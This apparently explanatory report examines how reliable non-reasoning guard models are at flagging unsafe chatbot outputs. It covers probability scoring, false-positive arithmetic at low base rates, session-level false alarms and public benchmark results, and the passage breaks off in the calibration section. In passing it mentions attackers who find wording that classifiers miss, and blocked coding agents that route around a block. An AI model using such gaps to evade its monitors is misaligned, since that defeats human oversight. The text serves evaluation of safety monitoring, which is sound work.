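# How reliable are language-model classifiers that judge unsafe outputs without reasoning?

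## What is an output safety classifier, and what does it mean to judge without reasoning?

An output safety classifier is a model that reads what another AI model has written and scores how likely it is to be unsafe, for instance by helping someone commit a crime or encouraging self-harm. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their main model because its training to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails. If the score is high, the company's software can withhold the answer, cut it off partway or send it for closer review. Most recent classifiers are themselves language models, called guard models. The cheapest to run give a verdict immediately, without writing out any reasoning first.

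*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot answers that they should go to the zoo and steal one. The guard model labels the question "safe", since there is nothing wrong with asking, but for the answer it returns "unsafe" and a code for criminal planning. It writes nothing else, neither an explanation that a person could check nor notes that could have helped it choose the label.

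### Reading a verdict from token probabilities

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To turn it into a classifier, engineers arrange the text so that the next token is the verdict. Inan and colleagues build an input with four parts: a policy that lists harm categories and describes what is safe and unsafe under each; an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot; the conversation itself; and a required answer format, which begins with "safe" or "unsafe". Each of these words is a single token in their model's vocabulary, so software can read both probabilities directly from one prediction. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) similarly append the opening of a structured answer, up to the spot where the label belongs, and take the model's scores for the possible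 labels.

A little probability always leaks to other tokens, so the last step is to normalise:

score = p(unsafe) / (p(unsafe) + p(safe))

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.72 and "safe" 0.24, with the remaining 0.04 spread over everything else. The score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.24) = 0.75. The operator compares this score with a threshold. The classifier flags the answer at a threshold of 0.5 but lets it through at 0.9.

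Google's ShieldGemma team uses "Yes" and "No" as labels, and in *ShieldGemma* (2024) adds two adjustable constants, a temperature T and a smoothing term α:

score = (p(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (p(Yes)^(1/T) + p(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

With T = 1 and α = 0, the values the team used in its tests, the formula reduces to the plain one. Raising T to 2 lowers the 0.75 from above to about 0.63. If α stays at zero, a higher temperature moves every score towards 0.5 without changing their order. It can therefore improve calibration (how closely the stated probabilities match how often the classifier is right), but it cannot make the classifier better at telling unsafe answers from safe ones.

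Some deployments don't keep the score. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a software wrapper for a later version of Meta's model that searches the generated text for the word "unsafe" and returns no number, so an operator who uses it has no threshold to adjust. Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, but this worked much worse than using token probabilities when Chegini and colleagues tested both on QwQ-32B, an open model, with its reasoning switched off. When they allowed at most 1% of safe items to be flagged, token probabilities caught 30.6% of the unsafe items on average and stated confidence caught 10.0%. They think this is probably because stated numbers come in coarse steps, so the threshold can't be set precisely.

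A classifier judges "without reasoning" when it writes no reasoning before its verdict. It still processes the full policy and conversation, but must reach its verdict in one pass. Chegini and colleagues read the label the same way in both of their conditions. In one, the label directly follows the input. In the other, the model writes out its reasoning first, so the label's probabilities also depend on that text. ShieldGemma is a non-reasoning classifier even though its prompt includes an instruction to go through the case step by step. The model must start with "Yes" or "No", and the score comes from that first token, so the explanation that follows can't affect it.

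### Prompt, response and exchange

The tiger example contains two tasks, prompt classification (is the user's message unsafe?) and response classification (is the chatbot's answer unsafe?). Inan and colleagues believed they were the first to separate the two, and they switched between them by changing the instruction's wording.

The term "response classification" doesn't specify how much of the conversation the classifier reads. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma judge the answer with the user's message in view. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reads only the answer. That can be too little to judge safety, since "Yes, both together, twice a day" is good or dangerous advice depending on which two medicines the user asked about. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "exchange classifier" for one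 that judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. By that definition, Llama Guard was already an exchange classifier when it judged responses. However, its training data has separate labels for prompt and response, while Cunningham and colleagues give the whole exchange a single label when they train their probes.

### Four designs that answer at once

The simplest design is a general-purpose model with a policy in its prompt. The ShieldGemma team used GPT-4 this way as a baseline, and turned the log probability of its first token into a score. This design needs no training, and you can change the policy by editing the prompt. But the base model (the pretrained model underneath the classifier) must be able to follow the required output format. When Inan and colleagues prompted plain Llama 2 7B without examples, it produced only malformed output. Newer small models follow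 the format better, and Chegini and colleagues could score Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models without fine-tuning.

The second design fine-tunes a decoder, meaning a model that reads left to right and generates text. It began with Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. Earlier moderation tools, such as Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service, used small models with a fixed policy and did not distinguish a user's words from a chatbot's. Inan and colleagues had an in-house team label 13,997 prompts and responses, and trained Llama 2 7B on three quarters of them for 500 steps, roughly one pass through the data. To train the model to judge by whatever policy it was given, they deleted the violated categories from the policy in some training examples and changed the label to "safe".

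The third option is a small bidirectional encoder, which processes each token using all the tokens before and after it and generates no text. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) puts the possible labels into the input next to the text, and a small network converts the model's internal representation of each label into a score. The model has 0.3 billion parameters and took 26 milliseconds to process a 64-token text, compared with 426 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on the same graphics card.

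Size explains less of that gap than one might expect. ShieldGemma's 27-billion-parameter version took only 85 milliseconds in the same test because it generates a single "Yes" or "No", while Qwen3Guard generates a short structured answer. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard were about equally slow. Most of the delay on short texts seems to come from generating tokens, but reading the input also adds time on longer ones. At 1,024 tokens, ShieldGemma took 314 milliseconds and GLiGuard took 73.

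The fourth design attaches a scoring head, a small added layer that turns the model's internal state at each token into a risk score as the model writes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a streaming guard that gives every token of the answer a probability for each of the labels "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". Training it requires a label for every token, which human annotators rarely supply. The team therefore cut unsafe answers off at each token in turn and had several models continue from there. They then looked for the first point at which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a second model agreed that the text so far was already unsafe.

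A classifier that scores each token still needs a rule for combining those scores into one verdict. Usually, an answer counts as unsafe if the classifier flags any token, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) follows this convention in its comparisons. The answer's score is then in effect its highest token score, so a long answer has more chances of a false alarm than a short one. To reduce false alarms, the Qwen Team requires two flagged tokens in a row. Its streaming guard scores around two points lower on F1 (an accuracy measure, defined below) than the version that reads the finished answer.

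A scoring head can also be attached to the chat model. The head in *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reuses what the chat model has already computed and adds 0.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 48 milliseconds to generate the token. Linear probes are the simplest version of this idea.

A reasoning monitor, by contrast, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Sharma and colleagues ran classifiers of this kind on 1,000 real exchanges from Claude.ai, and the one that judged outputs generated 250 tokens on average. At Xuan and colleagues' 48 milliseconds per token, one verdict would take 12 seconds. Faster hardware would reduce that time, but the classifier would still generate an average of 250 times as many tokens as one that gives its verdict in a single token.

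| Design | Example | Tokens generated per verdict | Earliest verdict on an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted general model | GPT-4 with a policy prompt | 1 | When the answer is complete |
| Fine-tuned decoder | Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | 1, more if it lists categories | When the answer is complete |
| Bidirectional encoder | GLiGuard | 0 | When the answer is complete |
| Scoring head | Streaming Qwen3Guard, ShieldHead | 0 | At every token |
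| Reasoning monitor | Sharma and colleagues' comparison classifier | About 250 | After the answer and the reasoning |

### Why checking the output makes people wait

A check on the user's prompt can run before or alongside the main model, and the user may never notice it. Artificial Analysis points out in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* that users are more likely to notice output checks, because the software may have to buffer text before showing it. Chatbot users are used to seeing words appear as the model produces them. If the classifier needs the finished answer, the company must either make users wait for it or show them unchecked text.

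A compromise is to check the answer at intervals as it is generated. The Qwen Team simulated this with its ordinary guard model by resubmitting the whole answer so far after every 32 new tokens. The answers in Sharma and colleagues' sample averaged 607 tokens, and an answer of that length would need 19 checks that together process about 6,100 tokens, ten times the length of the answer. Storing the earlier computation between checks removes much of this extra work. A scoring head avoids it by processing each token only once. It also seems to flag unsafe content at about the right point. In nearly 86% of 813 unsafe or controversial answers, the first token that the streaming Qwen3Guard flagged was in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first bad one.

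### Counting the errors

A fast classifier is of little use if its verdicts are wrong, and there are several ways to count wrong verdicts. In a hypothetical example, two classifiers, A and B, score the same 1,000 answers, of which 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe.

| Score | A: unsafe answers | A: safe answers | B: unsafe answers | B: safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 40 | 2 | 12 | 9 |
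| 0.9 to 0.99 | 30 | 7 | 48 | 8 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 3 |
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 880 | 20 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 100 | 900 |

At a threshold of 0.5 the two are identical. Each flags 80 of the 100 unsafe answers and 20 of the 900 safe ones, which gives these figures:

- Recall, the share of unsafe answers that the classifier flags, is 80/100 = 80%.
- The false positive rate (FPR), the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, is 20/900 = 2.2%. Some authors report specificity instead, which is 100% minus the FPR.
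- Precision, the share of flagged answers that are in fact unsafe, is 80/100 = 80%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and comes to 0.80.

Accuracy would be 96%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90%. Precision also depends on the mix of answers and would fall if unsafe answers were rarer, even with recall and FPR unchanged.

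Now suppose the operator can tolerate flagging at most 1% of safe answers, which here means 9. With A, a threshold of 0.9 is enough, and recall drops to 70%. With B that threshold still flags 17 safe answers, so the operator has to go up to 0.99, where only 12 of the 100 unsafe answers remain above the line. Recall at 1% FPR is therefore 70% for A and 12% for B, with the same F1. (This treats the edges of the score bands as the only available thresholds.)

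B stands out for making its mistakes with high confidence. Of the 21 answers it scores above 0.99, only 12 are unsafe, so it is very poorly calibrated at the highest scores, the range a strict operator has to use.

The ROC curve plots recall against FPR at every threshold. Many papers condense it into the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Joining the points from the table with straight lines gives an area of 0.894 for A and 0.886 for B, a difference most readers would ignore. The range below 1% FPR is only a hundredth of the curve's width, so even a collapse in recall there barely changes the area. Chegini and colleagues make this argument against average scores in general. They take it from privacy research, where an attack can score well on average and still fail to identify a single person at a realistic threshold.

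Another problem with published F1 scores is that they don't all use the same kind of threshold. Zaratiana and colleagues use 0.5 throughout. The ShieldGemma team reports F1 at the best threshold for each dataset, and the Qwen Team's averages use the better of a strict and a loose mode for each dataset. The last two methods require knowing the right answers in advance, which an operator can't do with live traffic.

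## How reliable must a classifier be before it can be deployed?

Chegini and colleagues chose to measure recall at 1% FPR because operators often have to keep their FPR below 1%. But when a classifier reads all of a company's traffic, nearly all of which is safe, even a 1% FPR can mean that nearly every alarm is false.

### Precision when misuse is rare

Take N exchanges, of which a share r is unsafe. The classifier raises recall × r × N true alarms and FPR × (1 − r) × N false ones. Precision is the true alarms divided by all the alarms, so N cancels out:

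precision = (recall × r) / (recall × r + FPR × (1 − r))

The same formula appears in *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting phishing websites.

Suppose that 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, and that a classifier has 40% recall at 1% FPR, the average that Chegini and colleagues measured for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model without reasoning. It catches 40 of the 100 harmful exchanges, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900. That makes about 10,000 false alarms and a precision of 0.4%. If the FPR were 0.05%, roughly the flag rate that Anthropic has reported for one of its classifiers on live traffic, and recall stayed at 40%, there would be about 500 false alarms, or 12 for every harmful exchange caught. Precision would be about 7%. This assumes that the stricter threshold does not reduce recall, which it usually does.

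The 100 in a million is an invented figure, and operators seldom know the real one. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. At 40% recall, the range looks like this:

| Unsafe exchanges per million | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 7% |
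| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting violent crime, calculates that at a base rate of 1%, recall must be at least 99 times the FPR for at least half of the flags to be right. At a base rate of 100 in a million, it must be at least 9,999 times the FPR. A classifier with 40% recall would then need an FPR of about 0.004%, and one that caught everything would still need about 0.01%. Raising recall from 40% to 100% improves the ratio of true to false alarms by only a factor of 2.5, while cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.05% improves it by a factor of 20.

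The FPR in the formula also has to be measured on safe traffic that resembles production traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector has an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, but its precision is only 7.6% at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, when attacks make up 2% of runs. Precision rises to 11.7% if all the safe runs are ordinary and falls to 3.9% if they all closely resemble attacks. A benchmark with many difficult safe cases can therefore make a classifier seem worse than it would be in production, and one with mostly easy cases can make it seem better.

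### False alarms over a long session

An AI agent on a long task may go through hundreds of exchanges, and a single false alarm may be enough to stop it. If errors are independent and each safe exchange has a probability p of triggering an alarm, then over n exchanges:

share of harmless sessions interrupted = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 200 exchanges per session, a per-exchange FPR of 0.05% interrupts about 9.5% of harmless sessions, and an FPR of 1% interrupts about 87%. To interrupt only 1%, an operator would need an FPR of 0.005%.

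Real errors are not independent. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that, without independence, a false positive rate (FPR) of p per exchange only limits the share of interrupted sessions to between p and n × p (or 100%, if that is smaller), where n is the number of exchanges. For an FPR of 0.05% and 200 exchanges, the range is 0.05% to 10%. Assuming independence gives 9.5%, close to the worst case.

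There are good reasons to expect clustering. A person tends to ask about the same subjects in the same vocabulary, and an exchange classifier rereads the earlier conversation every time, so a passage that confused it once stays in view. Subject alone makes a big difference. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.09% of harmless security questions, such as how a well-known data breach happened. If errors within a session were independent, ten ordinary prompts would trigger a false alarm about 3% of the time, and ten security questions about 78% of the time. (This classifier read prompts, not answers, but the confusion between attack and defence seems likely to carry over.)

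When false positives cluster, the same average FPR affects fewer users but affects them more severely. Suppose that one session in 200 is about a subject on which the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, and that it is never wrong on anything else. The average FPR is still 0.05% and there are as many flags to review as before, but only 0.5% of harmless 200-exchange sessions are interrupted, instead of 9.5%. Each of those sessions gets about 20 false alarms. A few users would find this classifier unusable even though most would call it excellent, so an average FPR should come with separate figures for the subjects and users with the highest FPRs.

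Even when false alarms cluster, the share of sessions with at least one can still be too high. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a linear probe that warns when an agent is about to leak a secret. At a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless model calls, stopping the agent at any alarm would have halted most harmless episodes.

A more direct approach is to set the threshold by session. The method in *E-valuator* (2025) records the highest score in each successful run of an agent and sets the threshold so that only the desired share of those maxima exceed it. This controls the rate of false alarms per session, regardless of how the steps depend on one another. The drawback is that a whole session counts as only one sample.

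Repetition also helps the operator. If misuse takes five harmful exchanges and the classifier has a 40% chance of catching each one, it catches at least one 92% of the time, again assuming independence. But misses cluster too, because an attacker who finds wording that the classifier overlooks can keep using it.

### How many samples it takes to establish a rate

Suppose an operator tests a classifier on n safe samples and sees no false alarms. If the true FPR were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". No false alarms in 6,000 samples therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the FPR is at most 0.05%. The exact minimum number of samples for this bound, from Gao's formula log(0.05) / log(1 − p), is 5,990.

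Common test sets are too small to confirm a very low false positive rate (FPR). XSTest, one of three sets that Artificial Analysis used to compare guard models, has 250 safe prompts, so even a perfect result on it can't rule out an FPR of 1.2%. ToxicChat, the largest of the three, has roughly 4,700 safe prompts, so a perfect result on it would limit the FPR to about 0.06%.

Passing with no false alarms is also difficult. A classifier whose true FPR is exactly 0.05% would produce three false alarms in 6,000 samples on average, and would produce none only 5% of the time. An operator who wants to allow a few false alarms needs a larger test. Allowing five, for example, requires about 21,000 samples to establish the same bound. Labelling errors also matter at this level. If one in 2,000 of the samples labelled safe is actually unsafe and the classifier correctly flags it, the measured FPR is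 0.05% even if the classifier makes no errors.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and come from the traffic the classifier will face. Six thousand exchanges from 30 long sessions carry much less information than 6,000 from different users. Traffic can also differ from the test. On one agent benchmark, Gao set thresholds to allow 10% false alarms, but the monitors produced 18.7% to 20.0% on new cases. Another benchmark had only 23 independent safe cases for setting a threshold. Even a 10% limit requires 29, so Gao's procedure did not set one.

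Operators can use live traffic to estimate an upper limit on the FPR without labeling any of it. When nearly all traffic is safe, the flag rate is an approximate upper limit, because false alarms can't outnumber flags.

### Why recall on real misuse is harder to measure

No such shortcut exists for recall. In the example with 100 harmful exchanges per million, a reviewer reading at random would find about one harmful exchange in every 10,000. Estimating a recall of 40% to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 harmful exchanges, so the reviewer would have to read about a million exchanges.

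Reading only the flagged exchanges takes much less work, but it measures precision and doesn't find the harmful exchanges the classifier missed. At a 1% false positive rate, the 60 missed exchanges are spread among 990,000 unflagged ones, or one in 16,500. If reviewers checked the unflagged exchanges and wrongly judged just 0.1% of the safe ones to be harmful, they would report about 16 false misses for every real one.

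Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates this imbalance. It describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions, rather than judging written content, and that reasons only about actions flagged by a fast first check. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, but it had only 52 examples of dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions. The classifier missed 17% of these, and with so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

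Developers usually fill the gap with invented attacks. In the same evaluation, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, a third of its miss rate on the real examples. The two sets test different behaviour, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the difference is a reason not to treat recall on synthetic attacks as an estimate of recall on real ones. Deliberate attackers make the problem worse because they adapt to the classifier, so recall against them depends partly on how hard they try. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of short attack prompts and 20.65% of those from automated red teaming.

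### What happens after a flag

A precision of 0.4% is far too low for some uses and fine for others. If a flag only adds an entry to a log, 10,000 false flags per million exchanges take up storage and reduce privacy somewhat. If a flag sends the exchange to a slower, more careful classifier, the operator has to run that classifier on 1% of traffic. Human review takes more work. At three minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 500 hours finding 40 harmful exchanges, compared with 27 hours at 0.05% FPR. If flagged exchanges are blocked, a 1% FPR means that users have 250 exchanges wrongly stopped for each harmful one. Blocking then makes sense only if letting one harmful exchange through is worse than 250 wrongful blocks, which could easily be true of help with a biological weapon but is hardly true of a rude joke.

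The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on what happens after a block. When Anthropic's coding classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to one retry. Anthropic says that a 0.4% false-alarm rate would be a serious usability problem if every false alarm ended the session. The system hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

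A classifier's reliability therefore has to be judged for a particular use. It is reliable enough to deploy if, at a threshold fixed in advance and on the traffic it will actually face, the operator and users can tolerate the response to its false alarms, and the other safeguards can handle the risk left by its misses. Showing this requires an upper confidence limit on false alarms, counted in the unit the response affects (exchanges for review, sessions for stopping an agent), and a lower confidence limit on recall that accounts for deliberate attacks. For blocking in long sessions, the arithmetic above suggests an FPR of 0.05% or less. A first check that only passes cases on for further review can be wrong much more often.

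A classifier can also be judged against what it would replace. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* sets the standard as being as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts. The company compared the two in a study with 1,053 paid testers, among other checks. Users had been approving 93% of those prompts, so the standard is not very high, and a classifier can meet it while still missing many unsafe actions.

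### Published targets and which error to favour

Some developers have published figures, but these measure different things. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that picks out anything to do with biology and passes it to a reasoning monitor. OpenAI chose a threshold that gave at least 95% recall, and measured 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision on data meant to resemble real traffic. The recall figure is for detecting biology as a topic, and most biology is harmless. OpenAI says that it favours recall and that its safeguards will sometimes block safe uses. Favouring recall is an easy choice for the first classifier, because a false alarm only triggers a second check, while the reasoning monitor never receives what the classifier misses.

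xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets a limit for the whole system, including the model's own refusals. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal benchmark. It kept this limit in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that December. The risk acceptance section of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June, mentions safety margins but gives no number.

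One critic objects in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI doesn't specify whether the limit applies with or without jailbreaks, and another version of the critique calls the company's thresholds "near-meaningless". The omission matters because miss rates can rise a lot under attack. A limit of one in 20 is also weak protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting an answer. The limit also doesn't count wrongful refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused every biology question would meet it.

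When Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose thresholds, they gave the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, the miss rate a weight of 5, and the false alarm rate on harmless security questions a weight of 2. These weights apply to rates, and safe prompts far outnumber attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a percentage point of false alarms affects 9,999 times as many prompts as a percentage point of misses, so the weights imply that a single miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a single false alarm on ordinary traffic. Google DeepMind's position is therefore much closer to OpenAI's than the tenfold higher weight on false alarms suggests.

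Artificial Analysis recommends a permissive setting for consumer chat and creative tools, where wrongful blocks drive people away, and a restrictive one for clinical tools and child safety, where a single miss may be unacceptable. This doesn't settle which setting suits a general chatbot, which serves both teenagers and working virologists.

How readily Anthropic's classifiers block requests depends on the subject. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's cybersecurity classifiers have a "safety margin", meaning that they deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four levels of risk, and the margin covers a large fraction of requests in the second-lowest level, which includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Whether such a block counts as a false positive depends on which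 requests the person labelling the test data considers harmful, so two companies could publish very different false-positive rates for the same classifier behaviour.

For biology the company went further and blocked almost all queries when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model, because it thought a miss could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier later reduced these interventions by about 85% in testing. Anthropic checked that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful content, but it published no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much misuse the broader blocking prevented.

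## How well do non-reasoning classifiers score on public tests?

Companies publish little about their own classifiers' errors, so most public evidence comes from running open guard models on a few shared test sets. The best reported F1 scores for judging answers range from about 70 to 95 out of 100, depending on the test. These scores don't show how a classifier would perform at a false positive rate of 1% or less, and they depend heavily on what each test's makers counted as unsafe.

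### What the test sets contain

Six sets come up repeatedly. Some test the judging of prompts, some the judging of answers, and three exist in both forms.

| Test set | Content | Labels | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | About 5,100 real messages to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna, about 7% of them toxic | People marked toxicity and jailbreak attempts | Prompts |
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts with dangerous-looking words and 200 unsafe ones; a later version adds answers | The makers wrote each prompt to be safe or unsafe | Both |
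| WildGuardTest | About 1,725 items, partly synthetic and partly written by people | Separate labels for harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals | Both |
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests; another version contains models' answers | Every request counts as unsafe | Both |
| BeaverTails | Questions with answers | People marked 14 kinds of harm; any one makes the item unsafe | Mostly answers |
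| SafeRLHF | Questions with answers, sometimes a safe and an unsafe one to the same question | Safety label for each answer | Answers |

A high score on some public tests means very little. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard gets a perfect F1 on HarmBench prompts, but a program that always returned "unsafe" would too, because the set contains no safe prompts.

The test sets also differ in what they count as harmful. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, switching the 8-billion-parameter model from strict to loose raises its F1 on ToxicChat from 68.9 to 82.8, but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis, a prompt set from NVIDIA. The model reads text equally well in both modes, so differences of this size come from the labelling policy. In *PolyGuard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues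 (2025) criticise guardrail tests because many use improvised lists of risks that don't match the policies operators have to enforce.

The problem is smaller for answers, where the two modes usually differ by only a point or two, because judging an answer involves less guesswork than judging a prompt. The Qwen Team suspects that some test makers allow borderline prompts because the chatbot can still answer them safely, while others want to block them.

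### Results on prompts

Artificial Analysis compared guard models on 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. It measured F1, recall, specificity and latency, and found no single best model, since some caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more safe ones. NVIDIA, which makes several of the models, was a partner in the project, although Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent. The results are only indirect evidence about output classifiers because the testers scored no chatbot answers and left the answer slot empty in templates that had one.

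Three of the models ran both with and without reasoning: NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 8B. The latency test sent 450 prompts one at a time and timed each complete response. These times include writing out the reasoning, but not the wait for other requests on a busy server.

The headline figure averages the F1 scores from the three sets with equal weight, so one XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one from ToxicChat. The sets also differ in how much of their content is unsafe, which affects F1. A hypothetical classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both XSTest and ToxicChat would have an F1 of about 92 on XSTest, where 44% of prompts are unsafe, and about 70 on ToxicChat, where 7% are. A low ToxicChat score may therefore just reflect the rarity of toxic prompts.

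A much larger comparison comes from Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, who ran 14 models on 79,331 samples. They rank the models by recall, on the grounds that a miss does more harm than a false alarm. The published recall and precision also imply each model's FPR, which changes the picture considerably:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Implied FPR |
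|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard 7B | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 46.8% | 89.1% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

The top-scoring model flags nearly half of the safe samples. Because 54.7% of the samples are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" would give an F1 of 71, with 100% recall. Eight of the 14 models scored lower than that F1. Strictness explains only part of Qwen3Guard's lead over the lowest-scoring models, since in loose mode it has nearly twice the recall of gpt-oss-safeguard at about the same false positive rate.

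Even those FPRs are hard to interpret, because the test largely measures agreement with Google's Perspective API, one of the older moderation tools that guard models were supposed to improve on. All the safe samples, and 85% of the samples overall, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text labelled using Perspective. Harsh and colleagues count a text as unsafe if any of seven Perspective scores exceeds 0.5. Raising that cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduces the share of samples labelled unsafe from 90.6% to 24.5%. It also reduces Qwen3Guard's precision from 96.5% to 33.8%, even though the model's verdicts stay the same.

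This may explain why Llama Guard caught 81% of the violent samples but only 12% of those labelled as profanity. A company can reasonably decide that swearing isn't a safety problem, but the benchmark counts that decision as a failure to detect harm. The paper also argues that larger models are not safer. But with only 14 models, which differ in training data and policies, the correlation between size and recall (r = 0.21, p = 0.48) doesn't show much either way.

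### Results on answers

For output classifiers, the Qwen Team's tests on answers are more relevant. They include the following F1 scores, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode:

| Model | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 78.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 75.4 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 81.4 | 57.6 | 78.5 | 86.2 | 77.5 |
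| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.5 | 45.2 | 67.9 | 89.8 | 69.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.4 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 86.3 | 49.9 |

Classifiers with an F1 of 87 can make very different errors, and the score does not mean that they are right 87% of the time. On an evenly split test, one classifier could get that score by catching 87% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagging 13% of safe ones, while another could get it by catching 77% of unsafe answers with no false alarms. The second would be very good for blocking live traffic, but the first would raise too many false alarms to be usable for that purpose.

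Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, retested 12 released guard models with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Their results for BeaverTails and XSTest answers match the Qwen Team's to within a point for Qwen3Guard 8B, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. On SafeRLHF, they report much higher scores than the Qwen Team for Llama Guard 3 (88.6 against 45.2) and WildGuard (92.4 against 64.2). Lek and colleagues kept only questions that had both a safe and an unsafe answer, then drew 1,000 question-answer pairs. That selection may account for the difference, or the two teams may have used different versions of the data or its labels. Neither paper explains the difference, so for now a SafeRLHF score is only comparable with others from the same paper.

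The fixed threshold also makes some models look much worse than they are. On the same SafeRLHF sample, ShieldGemma 2B has an F1 of 26.2, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, is 90.9. The model ranks unsafe answers well above safe ones but scores most unsafe ones below the 0.5 threshold. An operator with labelled examples could use them to set a lower threshold and recover much of the lost performance.

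Some classifiers are more likely to flag a safe answer when the prompt is unsafe. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe answers and paired each one first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe prompt. The correct verdict was "safe" both times. With the unsafe prompt, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for judging prompts and answers. In deployment, the first three could therefore flag a chatbot's polite refusal or harmless reply to an unsafe prompt.

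These models use the answer as well as the prompt. In the SafeRLHF sample, the same prompt came with a safe and an unsafe answer, so the prompt alone could not have separated them, yet Qwen3Guard and WildGuard scored around 90. The prompt seems to raise the score without fully determining it.

### Confidence and calibration

In October 2024, Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested whether guard models' probabilities mean what they appear to mean. They ran nine models on 12 public test sets and measured the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are right:

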